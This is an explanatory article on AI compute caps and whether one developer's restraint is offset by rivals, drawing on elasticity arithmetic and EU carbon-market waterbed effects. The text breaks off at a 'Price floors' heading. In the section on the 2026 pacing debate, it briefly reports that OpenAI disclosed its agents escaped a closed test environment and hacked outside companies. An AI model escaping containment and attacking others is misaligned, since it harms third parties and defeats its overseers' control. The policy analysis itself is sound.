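# Compute caps and reallocation: does one AI developer's restraint reduce total AI capability?

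## What is a compute cap, and why might one developer's restraint not matter?

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation AI developers may use to make their models more capable. "Compute" is the industry's word for the processing that AI chips do. More compute has reliably produced better models, so researchers and legislators have proposed caps as a way to slow AI development, and a few developers have held back without being legally required to. But one developer's restraint may not slow AI development as a whole. If a developer halves its training and gives up its lease on the chips it no longer needs, a rival can rent the same chips and train on them instead. Economists call a similar problem in carbon markets the waterbed effect: under a fixed emissions cap, a cut by one emitter frees permits that let others emit more. How well this comparison applies to chips depends largely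 on what limits the total amount of compute.

### Compute and its uses

The basic unit is the operation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Nearly all of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), a kind of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the two differ as distance differs from speed. Heim and Koessler's example is Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs

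312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in legislation, would take 100,000 A100s a little over five weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

Companies also count compute in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Newer chips do more work per hour, so analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, named after a later Nvidia chip. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the same number format, so an A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100. The ratio varies by task because chips also differ in memory and networking. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log its chip-hours by workload and record the chip type for each entry. Without an agreed weighting, a developer could make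 its research compute look smaller by choosing which chips to run the research on.

How chips are used matters as much as how many there are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. Deployment mostly means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Development includes the large training runs that make the news, as well as the many smaller experiments researchers use to find out what to train and how. Capabilities research, in the broad sense, includes all of this development work, along with generating training data and the developer's use of its own models to speed up the work.

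In a shorter presentation of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of one developer's compute, with 64% going to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to the classifiers that screen for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. After a deliberate slowdown, the same developer keeps all its chips but uses only 19% of its compute for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers. A developer that trains less may use the spare capacity itself, in which case the rival in the opening example has nothing to rent.

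When chips do come free, somebody else can use them, which follows from the same property that attracts regulators to compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and that one person's use of them leaves as much for everyone else. Hardware is tangible, its owner can shut others out, and only one party can use it at a time. Declining to use a training method therefore frees nothing for a developer's competitors, but declining to use 10,000 chips may make those chips available to them.

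### A shortage, a shared cap and an individual cap

Discussions of "limited compute" tend to run together three quite different limits.

The simplest kind of compute cap is a physical shortage, in which the limit comes from the number of chips available rather than from a rule. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain as "highly inelastic", meaning that output responds only weakly to price, and note that a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. In a shortage, a chip that one developer gives up tends to go to the next bidder.

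A shared cap is a legal limit on the total compute of all developers. Developers can trade shares of this limit or take up shares that others leave unused, so a developer that holds back frees up permission for others to use compute. An individual cap is a legal limit on each developer or each training run, and the holder cannot transfer any unused allowance to anyone else.

Take three developers, each spending 100 units of compute a month on capabilities research, and let the first cut back to 50:

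- In a physical shortage, the other two can rent the 50 units of chips. If they take all of them, the total stays at 300. If they take 30, it falls to 280, and the displacement rate (the share of released compute that others take up) is 60%.
- Under a shared cap of 300, the other two can take over the unused permission. They still need chips to run on, but if they have them the total returns to 300.
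- Under individual caps of 100 each, the other two are already at their limits. They can rent as many chips as they like for serving customers, but the total for capabilities research falls to 250 and stays there.

The protection in the last case is weaker than it looks, because an individual cap stops a rival from expanding only once the rival has reached it. Suppose the second developer had been using 80 units because it couldn't get more chips. After the first developer cuts its use by 50, the second rents 20 more units and reaches its cap. The total falls from 280 to 250, so the cut of 50 reduces the total by only 30.

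A cap's effect also depends on its form. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, distinguishes limits set as a percentage from limits set as an absolute amount, and lists controls on the supply of chips separately. A percentage cap applies to each developer, but the amount it allows grows with the developer's compute. If each developer may put 15% of its own compute into capabilities research, a rival that rents another 100 units may use 15 of them for that research. A limit on each training run restricts the size of a run but not the number of runs a developer may do. The "compute caps" that Sastry and colleagues describe, enforced through physical limits on the connections between chips, are closer to this last type than to a ceiling on the industry's total compute.

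These limits can also apply together, and the tightest one then determines the outcome. For example, a shared cap set above what the world's chips can deliver would have no effect until chip supply reached the cap.

### What the law limits so far

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have set a shared cap on training compute. Existing laws instead set thresholds, and a developer that crosses one takes on duties.

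The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26 operations, though Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that most of the law's provisions concern developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's central requirement, according to Brookings, is to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. A 2023 federal order also required reporting to the US government above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under any of these rules, a developer that meets the requirements may train ten such models, or one model ten times as large.

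Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should serve as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because compute is easy to measure and a regulator can estimate it before training starts. But compute is a crude guide to danger, and it gets cruder as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. They would base the choice of safety measures mostly on closer tests of what a model can do.

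The closest thing to a real compute cap is a California bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from April 2027 the bill would limit the percentage of its compute that each "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research over the previous twelve months and have trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP. Each developer's cap would grow with its total compute, and no developer could sell its unused allowance.

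Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they see ways for the work to move elsewhere. Startups outside the bill's scope could use the large developers' models to do AI research that wouldn't be counted, and the large developers might then get the results. The large developers could also shift their own research to models below 10^25 FLOP.

Other proposals would restrict development in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of the California bills, mentions a separate bill, SB 11, that would impose a moratorium. In Congress, the Ban Superintelligence Act would require developers to get federal permits for advanced AI work, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A permit system controls who may do the work, but it limits the total amount only if the permits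 together set such a limit.

### Restraint, and two meanings of "total capability"

Restraint is a developer's choice to put less compute into capabilities research than it could. Delaying one large training run does not necessarily do that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the pretraining (the long first phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran such a delay through his group's forecasting model and found that it set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland suspects this estimate is a little too low, and it depends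 heavily on the model's assumptions, but even a much larger setback would be well short of six weeks. If a developer uses the chips booked for a postponed run for experiments instead, it has rearranged its capabilities research more than reduced it.

"Total AI capability" can mean either frontier capability, which is the capability of the strongest system at a given time, or summed capability, which is the capability of all developers added together. The same act of restraint can change the two by different amounts, or even in opposite directions.

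Suppose three developers' best models score 160, 150 and 140 on an index of capability, and would reach 170, 155 and 145 in six months if no one held back. If the leader stops at 160 and the second developer takes over its chips, the second developer reaches 160 instead of 155. Frontier capability, the highest score, is then 160 instead of 170, and the sum of the three scores is 465 instead of 470. If the third developer stopped instead and the leader took over its chips, the frontier would rise above 170, even if the sum barely changed.

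Adding up index scores gives only a rough measure of total capability, because capabilities have no natural unit and two mediocre mathematicians are not equivalent to one great one. The rate of research progress across the whole field is therefore often a more sensible way to interpret summed capability. Whether the frontier or the sum matters more depends on the concern. Someone who fears the first system that humans cannot control will watch the frontier, while someone concerned with how many companies hold powerful models, or how fast the field is moving behind its leader, will care more about the sum. AI Futures Project focuses on the frontier, and describes pacing it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. This definition also requires choosing a jurisdiction, because a slowdown inside the United States is a different result from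 a worldwide slowdown.

### The pacing debate of 2026

The problem of holding back alone became a practical one in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development, and on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. They did not ask for a pause, and they held that competitive pressure kept any single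 company from slowing down alone. In September one of the signers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress" among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. Within days President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). In late November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, but he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

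## If one developer uses less compute, how much less is used in total?

If a developer withholds 100 units of compute from capabilities research, total research compute falls by 100 units minus whatever rivals add to their own research as a result. How much they add depends on how many chips the developer gives up, how many of those chips other users take, and what those users run on them. Estimating the second factor requires some economics.

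### What happens in a market

When a developer stops renting chips, the chips' owner has to find another customer, which usually means lowering the price. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) describes the same mechanism for fossil fuels: a policy that cuts one country's consumption lowers the price, and consumers elsewhere burn more. A lower price also discourages suppliers, who may switch off old machines or build fewer new ones. The displacement rate depends on whether buyers or suppliers respond more strongly to the lower price.

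Economists measure these responses as elasticities. Rutherford (2021), in *Yet More with Market Equilibrium Models*, defines the elasticity of supply as the percentage rise in the quantity supplied that follows from a small percentage rise in price. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price reduces supply by 0.5%. With a demand elasticity of 1, the same fall in price leads buyers to take 1% more. (Some economists give demand elasticities a minus sign, which the formulas below leave out.)

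Let p be the price of a chip-hour, q the restraining developer's use, D(p) the amount everyone else buys at that price, and S(p) the amount suppliers provide. The market clears when

S(p) = D(p) + q.

Now let the developer cut q by a small amount r. At the old price r units would go unsold, so the price falls by some amount Δp. Suppliers provide S′ × Δp less, where S′ is the slope of the supply curve. Other users buy D′ × Δp more, where D′ is the slope of their demand curve, written as a positive number. Together these two responses have to close the gap:

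r = (S′ + D′) × Δp.

The displacement rate is the other users' extra purchases, D′ × Δp, divided by r. The price change cancels:

displacement rate = D′ / (S′ + D′).

Slopes depend on the units of measurement, so elasticities are more convenient. Call the total quantity Q, the other users' quantity Qo, the supply elasticity η and the other users' demand elasticity ε. Then S′ = ηQ/p and D′ = εQo/p, which gives

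displacement rate = εQo / (ηQ + εQo).

Suppose one developer uses 20 of the 100 units of compute in a market and other users buy the remaining 80. The other users' demand elasticity is 1, and the supply elasticity is 0.5. If the developer cuts its use by 1.3 units, the price falls by 1%. The other users then buy 1% more (0.8 units) and suppliers provide 0.5% less (0.5 units), which together account for the 1.3 units. The displacement rate, the share of the cut that other users take up, is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%.

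The result is quite sensitive to the supply elasticity:

| Supply elasticity | Displacement rate | Fall in total compute per 10 units released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 62% | 3.8 |
| 2 | about 29% | 7.1 |

The displacement rate is also lower when the developers cutting back account for more of total compute use. If developers that together use 80 of the 100 units cut back jointly, the remaining users, who account for only 20 units, take up less of the freed compute. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the displacement rate is 29% instead of 62%.

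Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the supply-side version of this result, for a producer that leaves oil in the ground. They reject the claim that other producers replace every missing barrel, because that would happen only if consumers ignored the price entirely or the price never moved. When a buyer of compute cuts back, other buyers take up the full amount only if suppliers supply the same amount whatever the price. That is much more plausible, at least for a few months, when the suppliers own chips they have already paid for.

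### Where the formula needs care

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it is exact for large ones only if the supply and demand curves are straight lines. If the elasticities are constant and the developer in the example gives up all 20 of its units, the others take 64% of them rather than 62%, a negligible difference.

Steps in the supply curve matter more. The owner of an ageing fleet of chips may keep renting them out until the rent no longer covers the electricity, and then switch them all off. A small release of chips would take none of that fleet offline, so displacement would be complete, while a larger release might lower the rent enough to shut the fleet down. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (Perino, Ritz and van Benthem, 2019), a theoretical study of national climate measures inside larger carbon markets, deals with the same problem in permit supply by adding up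 the marginal effects over the course of a large change.

An estimate of displacement can depend heavily on which part of the supply curve it uses, as a dispute over oil shows. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* estimated that each extra barrel of production would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels. The arithmetic is the same as for released chips, because an extra barrel also lowers the price for everyone else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Keystone XL Paper Probably Wrong* objected that this figure relies on a supply elasticity of 0.13, taken from almost the steepest part of the supply curve. At an elasticity of 0.6, the estimate falls by more than half. Any single estimate of compute displacement has the same problem.

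The formula also assumes that the restraining developer's use stays fixed after its cut. This fits a developer that limits its chip-hours, but one that limits its spending will buy some of the compute back as the price falls. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* covers the case where all buyers respond to the price, including those who cut back. The share of the original cut that remains is then η/(η + ε), which is 33% in the example, compared with 38% when the developer holds its chip-hours fixed.

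Cloud companies may also keep their prices steady and ration chips through waiting lists. The chips one developer gives up then go to the next customer in the queue at the old price. Because the price doesn't fall, suppliers have no reason to cut back, so displacement is 100% whatever the supply elasticity. The formula would understate displacement in such a market.

Other users' demand may also shift. If customers leave the restraining developer because its models have fallen behind, its rivals will want more chips at any given price. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) analyses two similar effects in climate policy. Emissions move abroad partly because fuel gets cheaper there and partly because foreign firms gain a competitive advantage, and the two effects reinforce each other. The formula above includes only the price effect.

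### Months and years

Supply adjusts less over months than over years because most of the decisions that determine this month's supply were made long ago. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how long it takes to obtain compute at different scales. Renting a modest number of chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes around half a year. A new data centre typically takes one to two years. A major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then have to install them and bring production up to standard. A new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years.

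These lead times for expansion also affect how quickly supply shrinks. If a developer gives up 10,000 chips, those chips still exist the next month. A company with a half-built data centre will probably finish it. Lower demand may lead a manufacturer to order fewer machines, which would reduce the supply of chips perhaps two years later. Old equipment also leaves the market slowly because, as Rutherford notes, people rationally keep running obsolete devices they would no longer buy.

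The effect therefore depends on how long the restraint lasts and how long suppliers expect it to last. A manufacturer is unlikely to cancel a factory because one customer pauses for six weeks. Chip supply is almost fixed over such a short period, so the displacement rate for the chips freed by the pause is close to 100%, provided someone else can use them at short notice. If suppliers believe a commitment will last for years, they may build less.

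Displacement shrinks over time only if the elasticity of supply rises proportionally more than the elasticity of other users' demand. Other users also become more flexible with time. In the first month a rival may lack the engineers or networking equipment to use another 10,000 chips, but within two years it can plan around them. Suppose, in the same market of 100 units, that the supply elasticity is 0.05 over a few months and the other users' demand elasticity is 0.3. Displacement is then 83%. If over several years the supply elasticity rises to 2 and the demand elasticity to 1.5, displacement falls to about 38%. If they rise to 1 and 3 instead, it is still 71%.

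All these rates compare total compute with what it would have been without the restraint, which is hard to determine in a growing industry. Epoch AI estimated that, as of mid-2025, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. When everyone is expanding at a similar rate, a rival's new chips may have nothing to do with anyone else's restraint. Prest and colleagues face the same problem with oil. If a well in New Mexico produces one barrel less and another producer pumps half a barrel more in response, nobody can observe the connection, so estimates of leakage have to come from models.

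### Displacement under a cap

If a shared compute cap is binding, meaning developers have reached it, the total compute they may use is fixed. The supply elasticity in the formula is then zero and the displacement rate is 100%, so other developers use all the compute that one gives up. Perino and colleagues reach the same result for a fixed cap on emissions, because the permit price falls until other emitters have increased their emissions by the full amount of the cut.

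Suppose developers share a cap on research compute and can trade allowances under it. If one developer moves half its research chips to serving customers, it frees up part of its allowance even though it keeps all its chips. A rival can buy that allowance and move its own chips from serving customers to research, leaving total research compute unchanged. Keeping the chips therefore reduces the total only if the developer also keeps others from using its freed allowance.

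If each developer has its own cap, one developer's restraint doesn't raise the others' limits, but its unused chips may still move to rivals that are below theirs. Those rivals' research compute then grows by the amount they would have gained without caps or the room left under their caps, whichever is smaller. If they would have gained nine units but have room for four, they add four. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies put into internal research and development, which could work this way.

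A percentage cap can leave a rival little room to use extra compute for capabilities research. One option that AI Futures Project lists would require developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, or five of every 100 extra units a rival acquires.

### Chips that never reach the market

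A developer can slow down without giving up any chips. According to AI Futures Project, a company that does so can use the freed compute mainly to earn revenue by running existing models for customers, or to do safety research. The illustrative developer in Dean and Larsen's accounts does both. It moves most of the compute it takes out of capabilities research to serving customers, and it raises the shares for misuse classifiers and for research that does not advance capabilities from 4% of its total compute to 11% each. It still rents and owns as many chips as before, so there is no reason to expect the chip market to change.

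Prest's work on fossil fuels also helps explain why this succeeds. Cutting only demand lowers the price and cutting only supply raises it, but cutting both equally leaves the price unchanged and produces no leakage. A developer that takes chips out of research and keeps them has in effect made both cuts at once, as far as everyone else's research is concerned. Leaving the chips idle would have the same effect but cost more.

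Safety work can use a lot of compute. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) was on hold, the company estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model use it covers.

Some of the reallocated compute may still end up advancing capabilities. An outside company could rent a developer's models, use them to generate training data, and sell the data back to the developer. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside companies or train on customers' data. Safety research can also yield methods that make models more capable. In its modelling, the group assumes that a 25% allocation to safety research advances capabilities as much as an extra 5% allocation to capabilities research.

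One developer's restraint can also affect its rivals' research indirectly, through customers. A developer that shifts a third of its compute to serving customers will probably cut its prices or relax its usage limits, and some of its rivals' customers will switch to it. The rivals then have spare chips they can use for research, but less revenue to pay for chips. Which effect is larger depends on whether money or hardware limits their research.

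### Putting the stages together

The amount that reappears in rivals' research is a product of four numbers:

compute withheld × share released × displacement rate × share the new users put into capabilities research.

Suppose a developer withholds 100 units of compute from capabilities research, keeps 50 to serve its own customers and releases the other 50. Others take up 62% of the released compute, or 31 units. If they use 30% of that for capabilities research, about 9 units go to rivals' research, and research compute across the industry falls by about 91 units. Total compute use falls by only 19 units, because the developer still uses the 50 it kept and others use the 31 they took up.

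All these numbers are illustrative. The 30% is well below the 64% Dean and Larsen assume for a frontier developer, because many potential renters of a released chip are not frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the top developers, and that even Google and Meta divide theirs among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses.

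Other assumptions give very different results for the same 100 units withheld:

| Case | Released | Displacement rate | Research share | Added to rivals' research | Net fall in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 62% | 30% | 9 | 91 |
| Developer keeps all its chips | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0 | 100 |
| Developer releases everything | 100 | 62% | 30% | 19 | 81 |
| The same, with fixed supply, and frontier rivals take the chips | 100 | 100% | 64% | 64 | 36 |
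| The same, but rivals may use only 5% for research | 100 | 100% | 5% | 5 | 95 |

The table covers only chips. Under a binding shared cap on research compute, one developer's cut would not reduce the total in any row where rivals can take over its unused allowance and have the chips to use it.

Perino and colleagues also multiply their stages, calculating the change in total emissions as the local cut, times the share that does not leak to other places at a given carbon price, times the share that remains after the carbon price adjusts. They argue against merging the stages into one leakage rate, since the same rate can arise for different reasons that call for different responses. With compute, if restraint fails because the developer hands back its leases, the developer can keep them and use the chips for something else. If it fails because rivals use every extra chip for research, the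 remedy has to apply to the rivals.

The stages are not fully independent, though, and the research share is the easiest to get wrong. It depends on how the new users use the additional chips, which their average allocation may not predict well. A rival that devotes 64% of its compute to research overall may already have enough chips to serve its customers and put everything it gains into training. If such rivals took all the displaced chips in the first example, their research would grow by 31 units instead of 9.

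## What have carbon markets shown about cutting back under a cap?

Under a shared cap, whatever one participant gives up becomes available to the others. Governments have dealt with this problem in carbon markets since 2005, when the European Union launched its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS). The EU has since rewritten the rules several times, partly to stop the cap from undoing the climate measures of individual member states.

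### How cap-and-trade works

In a cap-and-trade system, a government decides how many tonnes of greenhouse gas a group of power stations, factories and airlines may emit in total. It issues one permit per tonne, giving some away and auctioning the rest. Each year every firm must hand in a permit for each tonne it emitted, and a firm that runs short can buy permits from one with some to spare.

Suppose two power companies, A and B, would each emit 100 tonnes a year without a limit. The government gives each 60 permits, so together they must cut 80 tonnes. A's first tonne of cuts costs €1, its second €2, and so on, while B's first costs €3 and its second €6. If each cut 40 tonnes, A's last tonne would cost €40 and B's would cost €120, so both gain if A cuts more and sells its spare permits to B. They trade until the last tonne cut costs each of them €60. A then emits 40 tonnes and B emits 80.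 Trading lowers the total cost of the cuts, but emissions still add up to 120 tonnes.

Now suppose a new law forces A to close an old coal unit, which cuts its emissions to 30 tonnes. A has ten more permits to sell. B will buy them only if they cost less than the cuts it is already making, so the permit price falls to about €30, where B gives up its ten most expensive cuts. B now emits 90 tonnes and the total is 120 again, so the waterbed effect is 100%. The law moved emissions from A to B and lowered the permit price, with no benefit to the climate.

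If A and B together wanted to emit only 110 tonnes, the cap would not bind, and a further cut by A would reduce that year's total. But most systems let firms bank unused permits for later years. The cap then limits total emissions over the life of the system, and a permit that nobody needs this year may cover a tonne emitted ten years later. According to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), firms in the EU system carried 1.75 billion unused permits into 2013, more than they have used in an average year since.

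The campaign group Sandbag (2016) objected to treating the supply of permits decades ahead as settled. Governments might cancel part of a large surplus, agree to tighter caps later because the surplus makes them look cheaper, or replace the whole system before firms had used their banked permits. On this view, the waterbed effect depends on what politicians do with the permits a cut leaves over. Two years later the EU adopted a rule for cancelling some of them.

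### Emissions that move through product markets

Emissions can also move without any change in the permit market. Carbon leakage is a rise in emissions in one place caused by a climate policy in another. A European steelmaker that pays for its carbon may lose orders to a foreign one that doesn't, and the foreign plant then emits more. The EU gives industry free permits partly for this reason. Carbon Brief's *Will reformed EU Emissions Trading System raise carbon prices* reports that virtually 100% of permits were free in 2005–2007, and 96% on average in the next phase.

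The same thing can happen between two countries under one cap. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Understanding overlapping policies*, call this internal carbon leakage and treat it separately from the waterbed effect. In one example, a country cuts its own emissions by one tonne by phasing out coal power, but the electricity it imports instead adds one tonne in a neighbouring country, so internal leakage is 100%. The closure frees no permits because the neighbour's power stations need them, so even completely fixing the waterbed effect would leave total emissions unchanged. For electricity and aviation, Perino and colleagues consider internal leakage more important than leakage out of the system.

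The two effects compound. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and internal leakage is 40%, 60 tonnes of the cut remain. A waterbed effect of 75% then cancels 45 of those, so total emissions fall by 15 tonnes.

Internal leakage can also be negative. If a country subsidises wind farms, the extra electricity may displace imports as well as its own coal power. A domestic cut of 100 tonnes might then bring a further cut of 20 tonnes abroad, and with the same waterbed effect, total emissions would fall by 30 tonnes. Leakage can exceed 100% if, for instance, a country closes a gas plant and imports coal power instead. In the published version of the paper, Perino and colleagues conclude that some national policies add to what the carbon price achieves, while others raise total emissions.

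### The Market Stability Reserve

By the early 2010s, European firms held far more permits than they needed. In *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, Perino, Willner and colleagues attribute this surplus to the financial crisis, overlapping climate policies and imported credits for emission cuts outside Europe. Between 2014 and 2016, the EU withheld 900 million permits from auction as a temporary measure, according to Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading*. The lasting change was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019.

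Every spring the Commission calculates the surplus, meaning the permits issued but not yet used, cancelled or held in the reserve. The surplus determines how many permits governments auction over the twelve months from September. These are the current rules:

| Surplus at the end of the previous year | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the surplus goes into the reserve instead of to auction |
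| 833 to 1,096 million | Everything above 833 million goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million permits for auction |

A reserve that only stored permits would delay emissions without preventing them. But in 2018 the EU decided to cancel, starting in 2023, any permits in the reserve above a certain number. It has cancelled 3.2 billion so far, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). That is about two years of emissions.

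Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, explained that a single firm's cut can temporarily lower the cap because some permits are cancelled. When a firm unexpectedly emits less, some of the permits it frees stay unused for a while and add to the surplus. A larger surplus sends more permits into the reserve. The number the reserve will eventually release hardly depends on any one cut, so the additional permits end up cancelled. Once the surplus falls below 833 million permits, the reserve stops taking them in, and other firms can use everything a cut frees.

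### How much of a cut lasts

The timing of a cut therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a surprise cut frees 100 permits at a time when the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year. It takes 24 of them in the first year and 24% of the remaining 76 in the second, which makes 42 in all. After five years it has taken 75. If the surplus then drops below the threshold, firms can use the other 25. A cut made only one year before intake stops would lose 76 of its 100 tonnes to other emitters. (The arithmetic slightly flatters the reserve, because a cut also lowers the permit price, and some firms respond by emitting more straight away.)

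Perino and colleagues estimated that, under the rules before the middle band existed, the reserve would eventually absorb between 12% and just under 100% of a surprise cut, with a larger share absorbed for earlier cuts. One researcher told Energy Ireland that the reserve would ease the waterbed effect mainly in its first five years.

When the surplus is within the table's middle band, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million, so it takes in one more permit for each extra one that firms bank. The surplus was 1,023 million at the end of 2025, so 190 million permits are due to go into the reserve between September 2026 and August 2027. If firms had emitted a million tonnes less in 2025 and banked the permits, the figure would be 191 million. A surprise cut can now last in full, as long as the permits it frees are still banked in a year when the surplus is within the band.

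Another condition is that the EU keeps cancelling permits. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop, so as to keep a larger stock for the late 2030s, when permits may be scarce. On October 20 negotiators for the member states and the Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise its threshold from 400 million permits to 700 million, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). The Parliament approved the deal on November 24 by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The old threshold applies until the new decision enters into force.

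Under the higher threshold, the EU would keep up to 300 million permits that it would otherwise have cancelled. The effect on any single cut in emissions is smaller, because on the Commission's figures the reserve should hold about 647 million permits at the end of 2026 and pass 700 million during 2027, at which point additional permits would again face cancellation. Ending cancellation altogether would have been a much bigger change, since every permit in the reserve could eventually have returned to the market.

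In July 2026 the Commission proposed further changes, halving the intake rate to 12% starting in 2028 and lowering the thresholds by 4% a year starting in 2029. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) welcome the falling thresholds, which would make the reserve respond better to a shrinking market. But they warn that the lower intake rate would weaken the reserve's ability to remove surplus permits permanently, as would ending cancellation.

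### Why an announced cut can raise emissions

The reserve works well when emissions fall unexpectedly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surplus was still large then, and the reserve absorbed permits as its designers intended. But governments seldom cut emissions without warning. They announce a coal phase-out years ahead so that companies and workers can prepare. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl showed in *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox* (2021) that such an announcement can increase total emissions.

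Their result depends on banking. Suppose a government announces that it will close coal plants in 2038, by which time the reserve will have stopped taking in permits. Traders now expect permits to be cheaper in 2038. This makes a banked permit worth less, so today's price falls too. Firms then emit more now and bank fewer permits. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in fewer permits, and the EU cancels fewer.

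Suppose the closures cut emissions by 10 million tonnes in 2038, but announcing them raises emissions by 4 million tonnes before then, while the surplus is in the middle band. The reserve then takes in 4 million fewer permits, so 4 million more remain available over the life of the system. When the plants close, nothing cancels the permits they free, so other firms use them. Total emissions are 4 million tonnes higher than if the government had never planned the closures.

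A tighter future cap has the opposite effect. Firms expect higher prices, so they emit less and bank more permits, and the reserve then cancels additional permits, making them scarcer still. Perino and colleagues see this in the price rally of early 2021, when expectations of stricter EU targets and buying by financial investors more than offset weak demand during the first pandemic winter.

The surplus is a poor measure of scarcity because it can grow either when firms need fewer permits or when they expect to need them more later. The reserve responds the same way in both cases. Between 2017 and 2021, the surplus hardly changed while the permit price rose roughly tenfold.

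### Buying permits and retiring them

A government or a private citizen can also counter the waterbed effect directly by taking permits off the market. In the two-company example, A could retire the ten permits that its closed coal unit no longer needs. B would then have no extra permits to buy, the price would stay at €60, and total emissions would fall to 110 tonnes. A would give up the roughly €300 it could have earned by selling the permits at the lower price.

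EU law allows member states to cancel permits when they close power stations. Germany cancelled 514,000 permits for plants that closed in 2023. Across the system, though, voluntary cancellations have been tiny compared with emissions. The European Commission counts 739,044 between 2013 and 2025, or roughly one for every 26,000 of the 19.6 billion tonnes emitted.

The reserve can also make retirement pointless. A retired permit no longer counts towards the surplus, so if the surplus is in the middle band, the reserve takes in one permit fewer and governments auction one more. The buyer has paid for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. Gerlagh and Heijmans pointed out this problem in 2019, in an article on what they called a "buy, bank, burn program". In such a program, the buyer holds on to the permit before retiring it. While it is held, the permit still counts as surplus and causes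 another permit to enter the reserve. The owner can retire it years later, when the reserve has stopped taking permits in.

### Price floors

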